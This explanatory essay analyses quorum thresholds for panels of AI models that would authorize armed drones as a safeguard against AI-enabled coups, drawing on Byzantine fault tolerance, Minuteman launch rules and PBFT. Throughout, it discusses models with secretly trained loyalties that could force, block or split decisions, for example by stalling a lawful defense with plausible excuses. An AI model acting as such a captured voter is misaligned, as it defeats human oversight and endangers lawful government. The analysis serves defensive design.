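# Byzantine fault tolerance thresholds for the authorization of force by several AI models

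## What would it mean for several AI models to authorize force together?

Requiring several AI models to authorize force is a possible safeguard on automated weapons. When a commander gives an order, a fixed group of models examines it, and the weapons act only if enough models approve. This is meant to make an AI-enabled coup harder. In such a coup, plotters seize state power by using machines to do work that once required soldiers and officials.

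The models may not be trustworthy either. A developer may have trained one of them to secretly serve a particular person or group, or an intruder may have altered it, so the rule for counting approvals must work even when some approvals are false. Computer scientists call a group of machines Byzantine fault tolerant if it can reach sound decisions even when some members send false information or interfere with the rest. The field's best-known result is that some designs, though not all ways of counting votes, require the total number of members to be more than three times the number of faulty ones.

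### Why coups have needed many people

A coup is an illegal seizure of power, usually by people who already hold some of it. In a military coup, senior officers use their troops. In an executive coup, a head of state dismantles the courts, the legislature and other checks on their power. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, an AI strategy research institute.

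In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can win a coup. Soldiers do not want to fire on their countrymen, and each wants to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to persuade every unit that the others have already joined them. They seize a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and rely on the lack of open resistance to make this believable. Davidson says a tenth of the army may be enough if the rest do not know how many of their comrades would resist.

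Even so, the plotters need that tenth, and afterwards they need a country that works. Davidson recalls that a military government in Ghana met such wide discontent that it gave way to a more democratic one. People can also refuse earlier, as several South Korean commanders did when they disobeyed orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. Their refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

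Automated forces could remove this check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace reluctant humans with systems loyal to that leader alone. These systems would be well beyond those of 2025 and able to do everything a soldier does. They describe four ways a small group could gain control of enough of them. Designers could build the machines to put a head of state's orders above the law. A developer could hide a loyalty in them that the military's tests fail to find. Someone with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over machines already in service. Or a group could build its own army, quickly and in secret. The likelihood of any of this is very uncertain. Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent but calls the number "very made up".

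### From several providers to several votes

Forethought's report recommends that militaries buy autonomous systems from several providers, so that a provider who had subverted its own products would still not have enough of them for a coup. It also recommends that several independent projects supply the AI, because separate manufacturers might otherwise all rely on one project to design and pilot their machines.

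The other remedy is to spread command among several people. Different officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general who wanted a large force would have to go through human subordinates, much as generals do now. Alternatively, a large group of machines could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. A bigger change of strategic objective could require more approvals, and a court could have the power to veto an unlawful order. The paper also calls for a remote off-switch in human hands that does not depend on a neural network behaving as its makers hoped. It describes all these rules as preliminary and acknowledges significant uncertainty about which would work best.

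In these recommendations, people give the approval and AI systems are mostly what they monitor, though one suggestion is that systems from several equally capable projects could monitor one another where the stakes are high. Davidson goes a little further in the interview, suggesting that an OpenAI system might control a robot while an Anthropic system could shut it down. He argues that a secret loyalty in one would give no strong reason to expect a matching loyalty in the other. This arrangement is close to a rule that two models must agree before a machine acts.

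A panel of models that votes on orders goes beyond these proposals. It combines the several suppliers with the several approvals, and it gives votes to models, whereas the report gives them to officials. Suppose seven developers each supplied a seventh of a drone fleet. A faction that subverted one developer would control a seventh of the drones, a larger share than the tenth of an army in Davidson's example. If each developer instead supplied one model, and every drone needed the approval of five of the seven models, the same faction would have one vote and control no drones. However, a faction that gained five votes would control the whole fleet.

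Speed is one reason to have models authorize force. Forethought warns in its list of policy ideas that lethal force may some day have to be applied at machine speed, and that human overseers will find it harder to keep up. But a state could use models without replacing human approval, by keeping every signature it now requires and adding the panel's approval after them.

### What happened when rulers divided their armed forces

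Rulers have long tried to protect themselves by setting armed bodies against each other, which political scientists call counterbalancing. The extra force may be a presidential guard, a militarized police or a militia. The political scientist Erica De Bruin told Hamilton College that this force needs to report to the regime independently of the military chain of command and have access to the places that plotters would try to seize.

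*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combined statistics on state security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. Coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced were less likely to succeed but no less frequent, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new security force. De Bruin's later book rests on a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, compiled from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, media stories and other sources (De Bruin, 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She included rulers for whom counterbalancing failed. Earlier studies had often looked only at those who counterbalanced and survived, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing had saved them.

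The rise in attempts is harder to interpret than the fall in successes. De Bruin thinks resentment in the regular army explains it. But rulers who already fear a coup are also the most likely to create a new guard, and she acknowledges that her data cannot rule this out, as Emily VanMeter points out in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services were associated with more attempts in the following year, while presidential guards and militarized police showed no statistically significant relationship. Armed counterweights also made coup attempts more likely to escalate into civil war.

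Jin's *Coup-proofing* cites 2012 work by Powell that found a different pattern. The number of effective ground combat organizations had no significant relationship with coup attempts or their outcomes, while the presence of paramilitary forces was associated with fewer attempts and fewer successes. De Bruin's evidence also concerns traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. It does not cover a head of state who overturns the constitution from within.

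How far this evidence applies to AI models depends on why counterbalancing works. Plotters who face several forces have trouble coordinating, because the commanders of rival forces rarely meet and would arouse suspicion if they did. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that this mattered less than some soldiers' incentive to resist. A presidential guard, for example, can expect a new regime to demote or disband it. A model on a panel has no post to lose and cannot fight. It can only withhold approval, so a panel works mainly by giving plotters more parties to win over, which is the weaker of the two effects among human forces. However, a machine that physically cannot fire without approval is a firmer obstacle than the difficulty of arranging a secret meeting between generals. The historical record therefore provides only modest support for a panel, and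 it also suggests that a new check may provoke the people whose power it limits.

### Proposal and practice

Published American rules call for human judgment over the use of force, and approval by several AI models remains a proposal. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but has never clearly defined the phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the requirement into law and specify what it means. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate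 a nuclear weapon. The article describes no provision in the directive or the draft that makes force depend on agreement among AI models.

Even joint approval by people still needs to be developed. Forethought lists "multi-party authorization schemes", geofencing and a cap on the autonomous force any one human may command among the rules that might make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents. In the same post, it calls the existing directive a weak foundation, since the department could rescind it at any time.

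The organization of unmanned forces is moving faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of November 30, 2026 sets a deadline of October 1, 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability. The command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. Many drones still have human pilots, and human officers would staff the headquarters, so the command would be far from the fully automated army that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Still, they advise spreading control over such weapons among several people, and a single headquarters makes it more important to know how many people must agree to an order.

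### Seven models and five approvals

Suppose a state keeps a fleet of armed drones that can take off only when five of seven AI models approve. The seven models are the *panel*, and its size is written n. The *threshold*, written k, is the number of approvals an order needs before anyone can carry it out, which here is five. The *gate* is the device or service between the panel and the drones that counts the votes and releases or withholds the weapons.

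Suppose an order arrives to send the drones to the parliament. The sender may claim that terrorists have seized the building. Each of the seven models receives the order with whatever evidence the sender chose to attach, and returns a signed vote to approve or refuse. The gate checks the signatures and releases the drones only if at least five models approve.

The group behind the order is a *faction*, a group inside or outside the state that is trying to control the use of force without lawful authority. It might be a president's inner circle, a few generals or the head of an AI company. A model is *captured* if the faction controls its votes. The company may have trained a secret loyalty into the model, hackers may have replaced it, or an official authorized to configure it may have told it to obey him. A captured model's vote counts the same in each case, because the gate checks only whether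 a vote is valid.

A captured model suffers from what computer scientists call a *Byzantine fault*, a failure in which a participant may do anything, including lie and work with other faulty participants. In a milder, ordinary breakdown, such as a power loss at one model's data center, the model's vote goes missing and the operators can see that it is missing. A captured model might give flawless answers through years of testing and then approve the attack on the parliament. It might refuse a lawful order, or tell one investigator that it voted yes and another that it voted no. Two captured models might agree on a story beforehand. A designer who plans for Byzantine faults asks only how many of the seven models could be faulty, without guessing what those models will do.

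Everything here assumes that the gate is sound and that the drones cannot fly without it. A faction that controls the gate could launch the drones without any votes. A panel also offers no protection against an army built in secret, since that army would have no gate.

Engineers judge such a system by two properties. *Safety* means the system never makes a wrong or conflicting decision. In the example, safety fails if the gate releases the drones against the parliament, or if half the fleet receives an approved order to attack the building while the other half receives an approved order to guard it. *Liveness* means the system eventually makes the proper decision. Liveness fails if the lawful government asks for drones to defend the parliament and the fifth approval never comes.

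Safety alone is not enough, because keeping drones on the ground can also do harm. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if a tenth of an automated force were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other nine tenths did nothing. A faction with a few armed units outside the panel's control might therefore need only to keep the state's drones grounded. Raising the threshold makes it harder to launch a wrongful attack but easier to block a legitimate defense. A single captured model could send the fleet against the parliament if the threshold were one, or stop the fleet from ever defending it if the threshold were seven.

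## How many models must a faction capture to force an action, or to block one?

The *forcing count* is the smallest number of captured models that can approve an order without help from the rest. The gate releases the drones once it has k valid approvals, so the forcing count is k. The *blocking count* is the smallest number of captured models that can stop every order by withholding approval. If b of the n models withhold approval, at most n − b approvals can reach the gate, and the order fails when n − b is smaller than k. The blocking count is therefore n − k + 1.

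If a launch requires approval from five of seven models, a faction must capture five to force a launch and three to block one, because three refusals leave only four possible approvals.

Forcing an action takes k captured models and blocking one takes n − k + 1, so the two counts always add up to n + 1. With seven models, the total is eight at every threshold. Raising the threshold from five to six means a faction must capture one more model to force a wrongful attack, but one fewer to block a lawful defense. Raising one count without lowering the other takes an extra model. With an eighth model, the designer can keep the threshold at five and raise the blocking count to four, or raise the threshold to six and keep the blocking count at three.

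Both counts assume that the uncaptured models vote correctly. A faction that tricks one of them into approving an attack needs four captured models instead of five. Getting two conflicting orders approved at once has a separate count.

### How large the panel must be

A designer can also calculate the panel's size from the number of captured models it must withstand. Suppose it must withstand *a* captured models that try to force an order and *b* that try to block one. To prevent forcing, the threshold k must be at least *a* + 1. To prevent blocking, the remaining n − *b* models must be able to reach the threshold by themselves, so n − *b* must be at least k. The panel therefore needs n ≥ *a* + *b* + 1 models, and a panel of exactly that size works if its threshold is *a* + 1. For example, withstanding four captured models that try to force an order and two that try to block one takes a panel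 of seven with a threshold of five.

If the designer expects at most f captured models and wants them to be unable to force or block an action, the panel needs 2f + 1 members and a threshold of f + 1, a bare majority. With two captured models, that means five members and a threshold of three. The well-known rule that a panel must have more than three times as many members as faulty ones would require at least seven. Five are enough here because every vote goes to one gate, which counts correctly and gives a single answer.

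A model that has broken down is less of a problem than a captured one because it cannot approve a wrongful order, but its failure to respond has the same effect on a lawful order as a refusal. With c captured models and d others out of service, *a* is c and *b* is c + d, so the panel needs at least 2c + d + 1 members. If one model is captured and two others are out of service because their data centers have lost power, the panel needs five members and a threshold of two.

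The same arithmetic appears in cryptography. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys, because every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Shamir replaced the locks with a secret number, divided into n pieces so that any k pieces recover it and any k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

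When k is two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each piece is another point on the line. Any two pieces determine the line and therefore the secret, but one piece leaves every possible secret equally likely. For higher thresholds, Shamir used curves that take k points to determine, and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. He pointed out that with n = 2k − 1 pieces, the owners can still recover the key after losing k − 1 of them, while a thief who obtains k − 1 of the remaining k learns nothing. If f = k − 1, this is a panel of 2f + 1.

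Engineers could divide a weapon's arming key in this way among the computers that run the models. Shamir noted that his example, a machine for signing company checks, holds no secret between uses and so needs no protection against inspection. A gate built on the same principle would store no key for an intruder to steal, but it would still need protection against tampering because it assembles the key whenever enough models approve.

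### What different thresholds give away

The table gives the forcing count first and the blocking count second. "Majority" means more than half of the models, and "two-thirds" means at least two-thirds.

| Models on the panel (n) | One approval | Majority | Two-thirds | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| 4 | 1 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 1 |
| 5 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
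| 7 | 1 / 7 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 7 / 1 |
| 10 | 1 / 10 | 6 / 5 | 7 / 4 | 10 / 1 |

On a panel of three or four models, a two-thirds rule requires the same number of votes as a majority rule. Under majority rule, adding a model to an odd-numbered panel makes an action harder to force but no harder to block. For example, two captured models can block an action on a panel of either three or four. Panels of nine and ten can both withstand four captured models, whether the faction is trying to force an action or block one.

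Adding models worsens the problems with both a one-approval rule and a unanimity rule. If one approval is enough, each developer who joins the panel gives the faction another way to get it. Under unanimity, each new member has a veto, and a power cut at one data center can ground the fleet just as a captured model can. Shamir described the same two extremes in how a company signs its checks. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate is safe but inconvenient. He warned that a veto for each member "can paralyze the activities of the group."

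### How a faction can win by blocking

At any threshold above a bare majority, blocking takes fewer captured models than forcing. If an action needs approval from five of seven models, a faction must capture five to order an attack on the parliament but only three to prevent its defense. Blocking is enough for some factions, as in Davidson's scenario where a small loyal force wins while the rest stand idle. The faction's own troops could also be human. Suppose a few hundred soldiers march on the legislature and its speaker calls for drones. The drones can't launch if three captured models withhold approval.

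The three models need only hold out until the soldiers have arrested the legislators, and they can give respectable reasons, such as unclear evidence or a legal question that needs review. During the attack, a request for more information has the same effect as a refusal. Blocking a defense takes fewer captured models than forcing an attack, and it is also likely to be harder to prove. A model that approves an attack on the parliament leaves a signed vote that investigators can hold against its developer, while one that hesitates over a defense leaves only a record of caution, which an uncaptured model might have shown as well.

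A faction may not need to capture any models to block an action. Jamming the link between a model and the gate, or cutting power to the building where the model runs, removes the model's approval as surely as capturing it would. The blocking count is therefore the number of models that must fail to approve, for whatever reason.

The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a formerly secret study of how to prevent unwanted launches of a new nuclear missile, mentions the "unsafety" of an oversafe system. It says that having no missiles would rule out an unwanted launch but would leave the country in the least safe military posture.

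A faction gains less by blocking the use of drones if the state can also defend the legislature with crewed aircraft and infantry that don't need the models' authorization. But the faction might win over those units without capturing any model.

### When refusal is the dangerous outcome

So far the same threshold has applied to every order, but the harm done by a wrong approval or a wrong refusal depends on what the order is for.

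The main danger with an order to attack is a wrongful approval, and the forcing count measures the protection against it. With an order to defend, a wrongful refusal can be as bad, and the blocking count matters more. A designer might therefore require six approvals of seven for an attack and only three for a defense, which gives the defense a blocking count of five. But plotters can describe their attack on a parliament as a defense against terrorists, and if the gate accepts that label, three captured models are enough to force the attack. A lower threshold for defense is safe only if the gate can enforce the difference physically, for instance by limiting where the drones may fly and which weapons they can use.

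An order to stand down calls the drones back to base and keeps them there, so a wrongful stand-down has the same result as blocking. A designer may overlook this because the order looks harmless, and let just one or two models issue it. If s approvals are enough to ground the fleet, the faction can paralyze it by capturing either s models or n − k + 1 models, whichever is fewer. Letting any one of the seven models order a stand-down would cut the number the faction must capture from three to one.

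The two counts reverse when the models vote on stopping an action already under way. Suppose uncaptured models approved a drone strike because of forged evidence, and the forgery is discovered while the drones are in the air. If the order to stop also needs approval from five of the seven models, three captured models can keep the attack going by withholding theirs, although the faction would have needed five to start it. More generally, if a stop needs approval from s of the n models, n − s + 1 captured models can prevent it, and s captured models can call off a lawful defense.

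To make a wrongful attack as hard to continue as it was to start, the designer sets n − s + 1 equal to k. This gives s = n − k + 1, which is three in the example. The gate can instead require the models to keep renewing their approval during the flight, which has the same effect without a separate stop order. The drones turn back when fewer than five models still approve, so any three can recall them. A faction with three captured models could therefore recall a defensive launch, but it could already have blocked that launch. Continuous renewal also makes the drones depend on a working link all the way to the target, so jamming could send them home. No stop rule helps after a drone has fired.

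### The Minuteman launch rules

The United States has used voting rules for nuclear missiles since the 1960s. A 1961 U.S. Air Force study describes squadrons of fifty Minuteman missiles in unattended underground silos. Buried cable connects each squadron to five launch centers, with two officers in each center.

Under the two-person rule, neither officer in a center can perform a critical task alone. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* says both officers had to turn their launch keys in unison, at switches twelve feet apart. They kept the keys in a small red safe, and the University of Arkansas Press's *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) adds that the safe had two combination locks, so that neither could open it alone. The officers form a unanimous panel of two, so a faction needs both of them to force a vote and only one to block it.

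A successful turn of the keys sends a "launch vote", and a launch requires votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article on the current Minuteman III. A squadron has five centers, so k is two and n is five. The forcing count is therefore two centers, and the blocking count is four.

| Level | Rule | Forcing count | Blocking count |
|---|---|---|---|
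| Inside one launch center | 2 of 2 officers | 2 officers | 1 officer |
| Across the squadron | 2 of 5 centers | 2 centers | 4 centers |
| Both rules together | Both officers in each of 2 centers | 4 officers | 4 officers |

In the last row, the four officers who can force a launch make up two complete crews, while the four who can block a launch are each at a different center.

Two of five is less than a majority. By the formula *a* + *b* + 1, it withstands one rogue center and the loss of three others. That suited a force that had to be able to fire back after a nuclear attack destroyed most of its launch centers. A state that worries more about a coup than about losing its data centers in a war would have less reason to set its threshold so low.

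Aircraft provide a way around a block on the ground. The Park Service notes that the second vote could come from an airborne command center. But according to the University of Arkansas Press, the aircraft's crew can control the missiles only when the ground crews allow it or when a silo has lost contact with the launch centers.

### A power to delay, and its flaws

In the 1961 Minuteman system, if one launch center sent a launch order, another could send an "inhibit" order that put the missiles on hold. This was meant to stop a crew that had acted from error, confusion or disloyalty. But an enemy agent in a launch center could use the same order to block a launch the country needed, so the designers made it a delay rather than a veto. A second launch order, from a different center, started the countdown regardless. According to Wiese, the same principle applies today, and several centers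 can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch.

The delay mattered because the threshold could fall from two centers to one. If only one center survived an attack, it could still launch the squadron after waiting six hours. A rogue center might have tried to use this rule in peacetime, but the other crews could have stopped it with an inhibit order.

The U.S. Air Force committee found a fault in this arrangement. After a launch order and then an inhibit order, the first launch vote still counted, so one more launch order from another center would fire the missiles. Until someone visited every silo to clear the vote, a faction needed only one center to force a launch instead of two, at a time when crews were tense and waiting for orders. "A psychotic can now act effectively," the committee wrote. It recommended that the missiles reset themselves after a short delay. The same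 fault could arise on a panel of models if approvals never expired, because a faction could collect one mistaken approval this month and another the next until it had enough to force an action.

Expiring votes meant that a lone surviving center again could not launch, since it could never assemble two votes. One proposal in the 1961 study was a roll call, in which a center would send a coded request for status to the whole squadron. If no other center replied, its own launch order would be enough. This would have kept the missiles usable after an attack, but it would also have let someone who controlled one center launch by cutting off the other four. A panel that lowers its threshold whenever models stop responding would have the same weakness.

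The committee also found that one technician could bypass the votes by reaching the decoding equipment in a silo during maintenance and learning the launch codes. With enough time, the technician could generate two launch orders and fire the entire squadron, although a launch officially required four officers. A forcing count therefore holds only if the gate can reject forged votes. The committee recommended that the codes erase themselves as soon as anyone opened the equipment. It also thought two people were too few for a system that could fire fifty missiles at once, and suggested a wall between the two officers in each center so that one could not coerce the other.

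### An outside key

The crews did not always keep to the two-person rule either. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that they had long slept on duty in violation of it. Commanders wanted to save money by using fewer crews and decided to permit naps, so they needed another safeguard. In 1977 they replaced the panels that unlocked the missiles, and crews then had to enter a code that arrived only with the launch order from higher authority. Before that, Blair says, the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch a missile. Blair's evidence includes a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and an official history that says the 1977 change removed the launch centers' independent ability to launch.

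If Blair is right, before 1977 four officers in two centers could physically launch a squadron's missiles without the president, but afterwards even all ten officers together could not. The protection came from adding a participant whose consent is always necessary. This also made blocking easier, because whoever holds the code can now prevent a launch by withholding it.

If a state required a human official's signature as well as five of seven model approvals, attacks would be harder to force, but defenses would be easier to block. A faction would need the official and five models to force an attack, and either the official or three models to block a defense. Letting a second official sign in the first one's absence would make blocking harder, but would also give a faction trying to force an attack a second person to recruit.

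The Minuteman precedent has a large limit as a guide to preventing coups, because launch officers check that an order is authentic and do not vote on whether it is wise or lawful. Only the president could authorize a launch, and Wiese reports that the crews' reliability screening helps remove people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. Requiring votes from two launch centers protects against crews who act without the president but does little against a president who sends valid codes for an unlawful purpose. To guard against such a president, the models on a panel would have to judge the order itself, including who would be harmed and whether the law allows it.

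## Why does Byzantine agreement need more than three times as many participants as traitors?

So far every vote has gone to a single gate, so a captured model could only approve an order, refuse it or stay silent. It can do more harm when several machines count the votes separately, because it can send an approval to one machine and a refusal to another. Telling different participants different things, or signing two conflicting votes, is called *equivocation*. It may lead the machines to different decisions even if each one counts correctly. Under common conditions, a group can rule out such disagreement only if it has more than three times as many members as traitors.

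### Where the problem came from

In the late 1970s, researchers at SRI International were working on SIFT, a NASA-sponsored project to build a reliable system from several ordinary computers. If one computer failed, the rest would outvote it. According to Lamport's later note on the work, engineers generally assumed that three computers could withstand one failure.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proves that withstanding f faulty computers takes at least 3f + 1 computers. One of its examples is a group of computers that synchronize their clocks by exchanging readings and averaging them. A faulty computer may report different times to different neighbors, so the neighbors calculate different averages. Shostak found a solution for four computers and proved that smaller groups could not work, Pease extended the solution to any number of faults,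 and Lamport added a version with digital signatures.

Lamport added the generals two years later. He had noticed that the dining philosophers problem got a lot of attention because it came with a story, and he wanted a story for this problem too. He first made the generals Albanian, assuming no Albanians would be around to object, but a colleague reminded him that some live outside Albania. Some of the people who most needed the result didn't hear of it. In 1997, a former Boeing employee told Lamport that the company's passenger-plane designers took the problem into account, but that its military aircraft and space station teams had not understood it in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

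In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe an army camped around an enemy city. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. Some of them are traitors, possibly including the commander. A solution must meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

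The problem would be trivial without the second condition, since the lieutenants could agree to retreat whatever the commander said. A group in which everyone votes can use the same solution. Each general takes a turn as commander and sends out his opinion, so all the loyal generals get the same list of opinions and can count it the same way. A few traitors can then change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided.

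Neither condition requires the order to be a good one. If a traitorous commander orders everyone to attack and every loyal lieutenant obeys, both conditions hold. Similarly, Lamport and colleagues note that when a radar is faulty, agreement can ensure that every computer uses the same reading, but not that the reading is correct.

### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, one of the three is a traitor, and their messages are unsigned. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack. Lieutenant 1 then asks Lieutenant 2 what order he received, and Lieutenant 2 answers "retreat."

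If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal, and the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. But the commander may instead have told Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 may be reporting his order truthfully. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he attacks in the second case too.

Lieutenant 2 has the same problem with the orders swapped. The commander told him to retreat, and Lieutenant 1 says the order was to attack. If Lieutenant 1 is lying, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, so he retreats whenever he receives these messages.

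| Traitor | Order to Lieutenant 1 | Order to Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 1 reports | Lieutenant 2 reports | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "Attack" | "Retreat" | Lieutenant 1 attacks |
| Commander | Attack | Retreat | "Attack" | "Retreat" | Both do the same |
| Lieutenant 1 | Retreat | Retreat | "Attack" | "Retreat" | Lieutenant 2 retreats |

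Lieutenant 1 cannot tell the first row from the second, and Lieutenant 2 cannot tell the second from the third. So when the commander is the traitor, one lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which breaks the first condition.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues give the rigorous proof in the 1980 paper. In it, the participants can question each other forever, passing on reports such as "he told me that you told him." The proof shows how the traitor can answer at every step so that each loyal participant receives the same messages it could receive if the other loyal participant were the liar.

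The problem remains unsolvable for three generals even if the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time set by a loyal commander. If three generals could do this, the commander could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat." A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. One with a time in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. This would solve the original problem, which is impossible for three generals.

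### From three generals to any number

The result for three generals also applies to larger groups in which a third are traitors. Suppose a method let six generals withstand two traitors. Three generals could use it if each played the parts of two of the six, working out what those two would send and decide. A single traitor among the three would control two of the six parts, which the method can withstand. The three generals would therefore reach agreement despite a traitor, which has been proved impossible.

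The same argument works for any group of at most 3f generals with f traitors, because three generals can each simulate up to f of its members. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors.

Four generals are enough to withstand one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two. Each then follows the majority of the three messages he has received, or retreats if there is no majority.

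Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each receive "attack" from the commander and from each other, so they attack whatever Lieutenant 3 says. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third. All three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received, so each has two votes to attack and one to retreat, and all three attack. Whatever the commander sends, the lieutenants hold the same three values and make the same choice.

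With more traitors, the lieutenants must also check reports about reports, and tolerating f traitors takes f + 1 rounds of messages. The number of messages needed grows quickly, from nine for four generals with one traitor to 156 for seven generals with two.

### The same number from overlapping quorums

The generals can detect a missing message, but on a real network, a participant who hears nothing cannot tell whether the sender has crashed, is refusing to answer or has a slow connection. The group therefore needs a *quorum*, a set of participants large enough to decide without waiting for the rest.

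Let q be the size of a quorum drawn from n participants, of whom f may be traitors. q can be at most n − f, because otherwise the traitors could prevent every decision by staying silent. Quorums must also be large enough to prevent two conflicting decisions. Any two quorums have at least 2q − n members in common. If all of those members are traitors, they can support one decision in the first quorum and the opposite decision in the second. The overlap must therefore be larger than f, so that it includes at least one honest participant, who will support only one of the two.

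Together, the requirements are:

- 2q − n > f
- q ≤ n − f

Two quorums of size q must share more than f members, so 2q − n > f. Substituting the largest allowed quorum, q = n − f, gives 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f. With n = 3f + 1, the quorum is 2f + 1 and any two quorums share at least f + 1 members.

With six participants and two traitors, a quorum can have at most four members, and two quorums of four may have only the two traitors in common. A seventh participant allows quorums of five, which share at least three members. Pease and colleagues used this kind of overlap in 1980 to prove that their general solution works.

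Launching the drones in the earlier example also requires a quorum of five out of seven. If an order needs approval from k of a panel's n models, the minimum overlap between two quorums is 2k − n. This is the *splitting count*, the smallest number of captured models that can get two conflicting orders approved when the other models are divided. With five of seven, it is three. The three captured models approve both orders, the other four split two and two, and each order gets five approvals. A faction therefore needs five models to force an order of its own choosing, but only three to exploit an honest disagreement, provided that both orders can take effect.

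When participants can fail only by crashing, a group can tolerate f failures with just 2f + 1 members. Such participants never support two conflicting decisions, so it is enough for any two quorums to share one member. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) describes a system of this kind that Liskov's group built in the 1980s.

### How Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance works

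*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) turned the quorum rule into a working system, usually called PBFT. It runs a service, such as a file store, on several computers called replicas, which must carry out the same requests in the same order. If requests to arm and disarm a drone arrive at about the same time, replicas that process them in different orders will have conflicting records of whether the drone is armed.

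Suppose there are four replicas, of which one may be faulty. One replica is the *primary*, which proposes the order of requests, and the other three are backups. Each request goes through these steps:

1. A client signs a request and sends it to the primary.
2. In the *pre-prepare* phase, the primary gives the request a number, such as 25, and sends it to the backups. A backup accepts the proposal only if the signatures are valid and it has not already accepted a different request as number 25.
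3. In the *prepare* phase, each backup that accepted the proposal sends a signed message to all the other replicas. A replica treats the request as prepared when it has the primary's proposal and matching messages from two backups, one of which may be itself.
4. In the *commit* phase, each replica that has prepared the request announces this to the others. A replica carries out the request when it has three matching announcements, including its own, and has finished all the requests with lower numbers.
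5. The replicas send their results to the client, which accepts a result when two replicas give the same one.

A faulty primary might send some backups one request as number 25 and send others a different request with the same number. The two requests cannot both become prepared, because each would need support from three of the four replicas. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of which is honest, and an honest replica supports only one request for each number. The client needs only two matching results because at least one of them comes from an honest replica, which replies only after the earlier steps are complete.

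The commit phase protects decisions when the primary fails. Suppose one replica has carried out request 25 and the primary then stops responding. When the backups' timers run out, the replicas begin a *view change*, which makes the next replica in line the primary. The new primary collects reports from three replicas, including itself, about the requests they have prepared. The replica that carried out request 25 had waited for three announcements, so at least two honest replicas had prepared the request, and any group of three includes at least one of them. That replica's report contains signed messages proving the request was prepared, so the new primary must propose it again as number 25.

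The replicas could not settle this by majority vote. Liskov points out that as many as 2f replicas might claim that the number belonged to a different request. These would be f liars and f honest replicas misled by a lying primary. The protocol must therefore accept signed evidence from a quorum even if only one honest replica presents it and those 2f replicas contradict it.

PBFT uses timers only to keep decisions from stalling, so an attacker who delays messages can slow decisions down but cannot cause conflicting ones. Some earlier systems removed replicas that seemed too slow. Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker could exploit this by delaying honest replicas until the group expelled them, which is usually easier than taking control of them. The roll call proposed for the Minuteman missiles had a similar weakness.

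In a test by PBFT's designers, a file service running on PBFT was only 3 percent slower than a standard one on a single machine, despite the extra messages. Adding a fifth or sixth replica would slow the system without letting it tolerate a second faulty replica, which requires seven in total.

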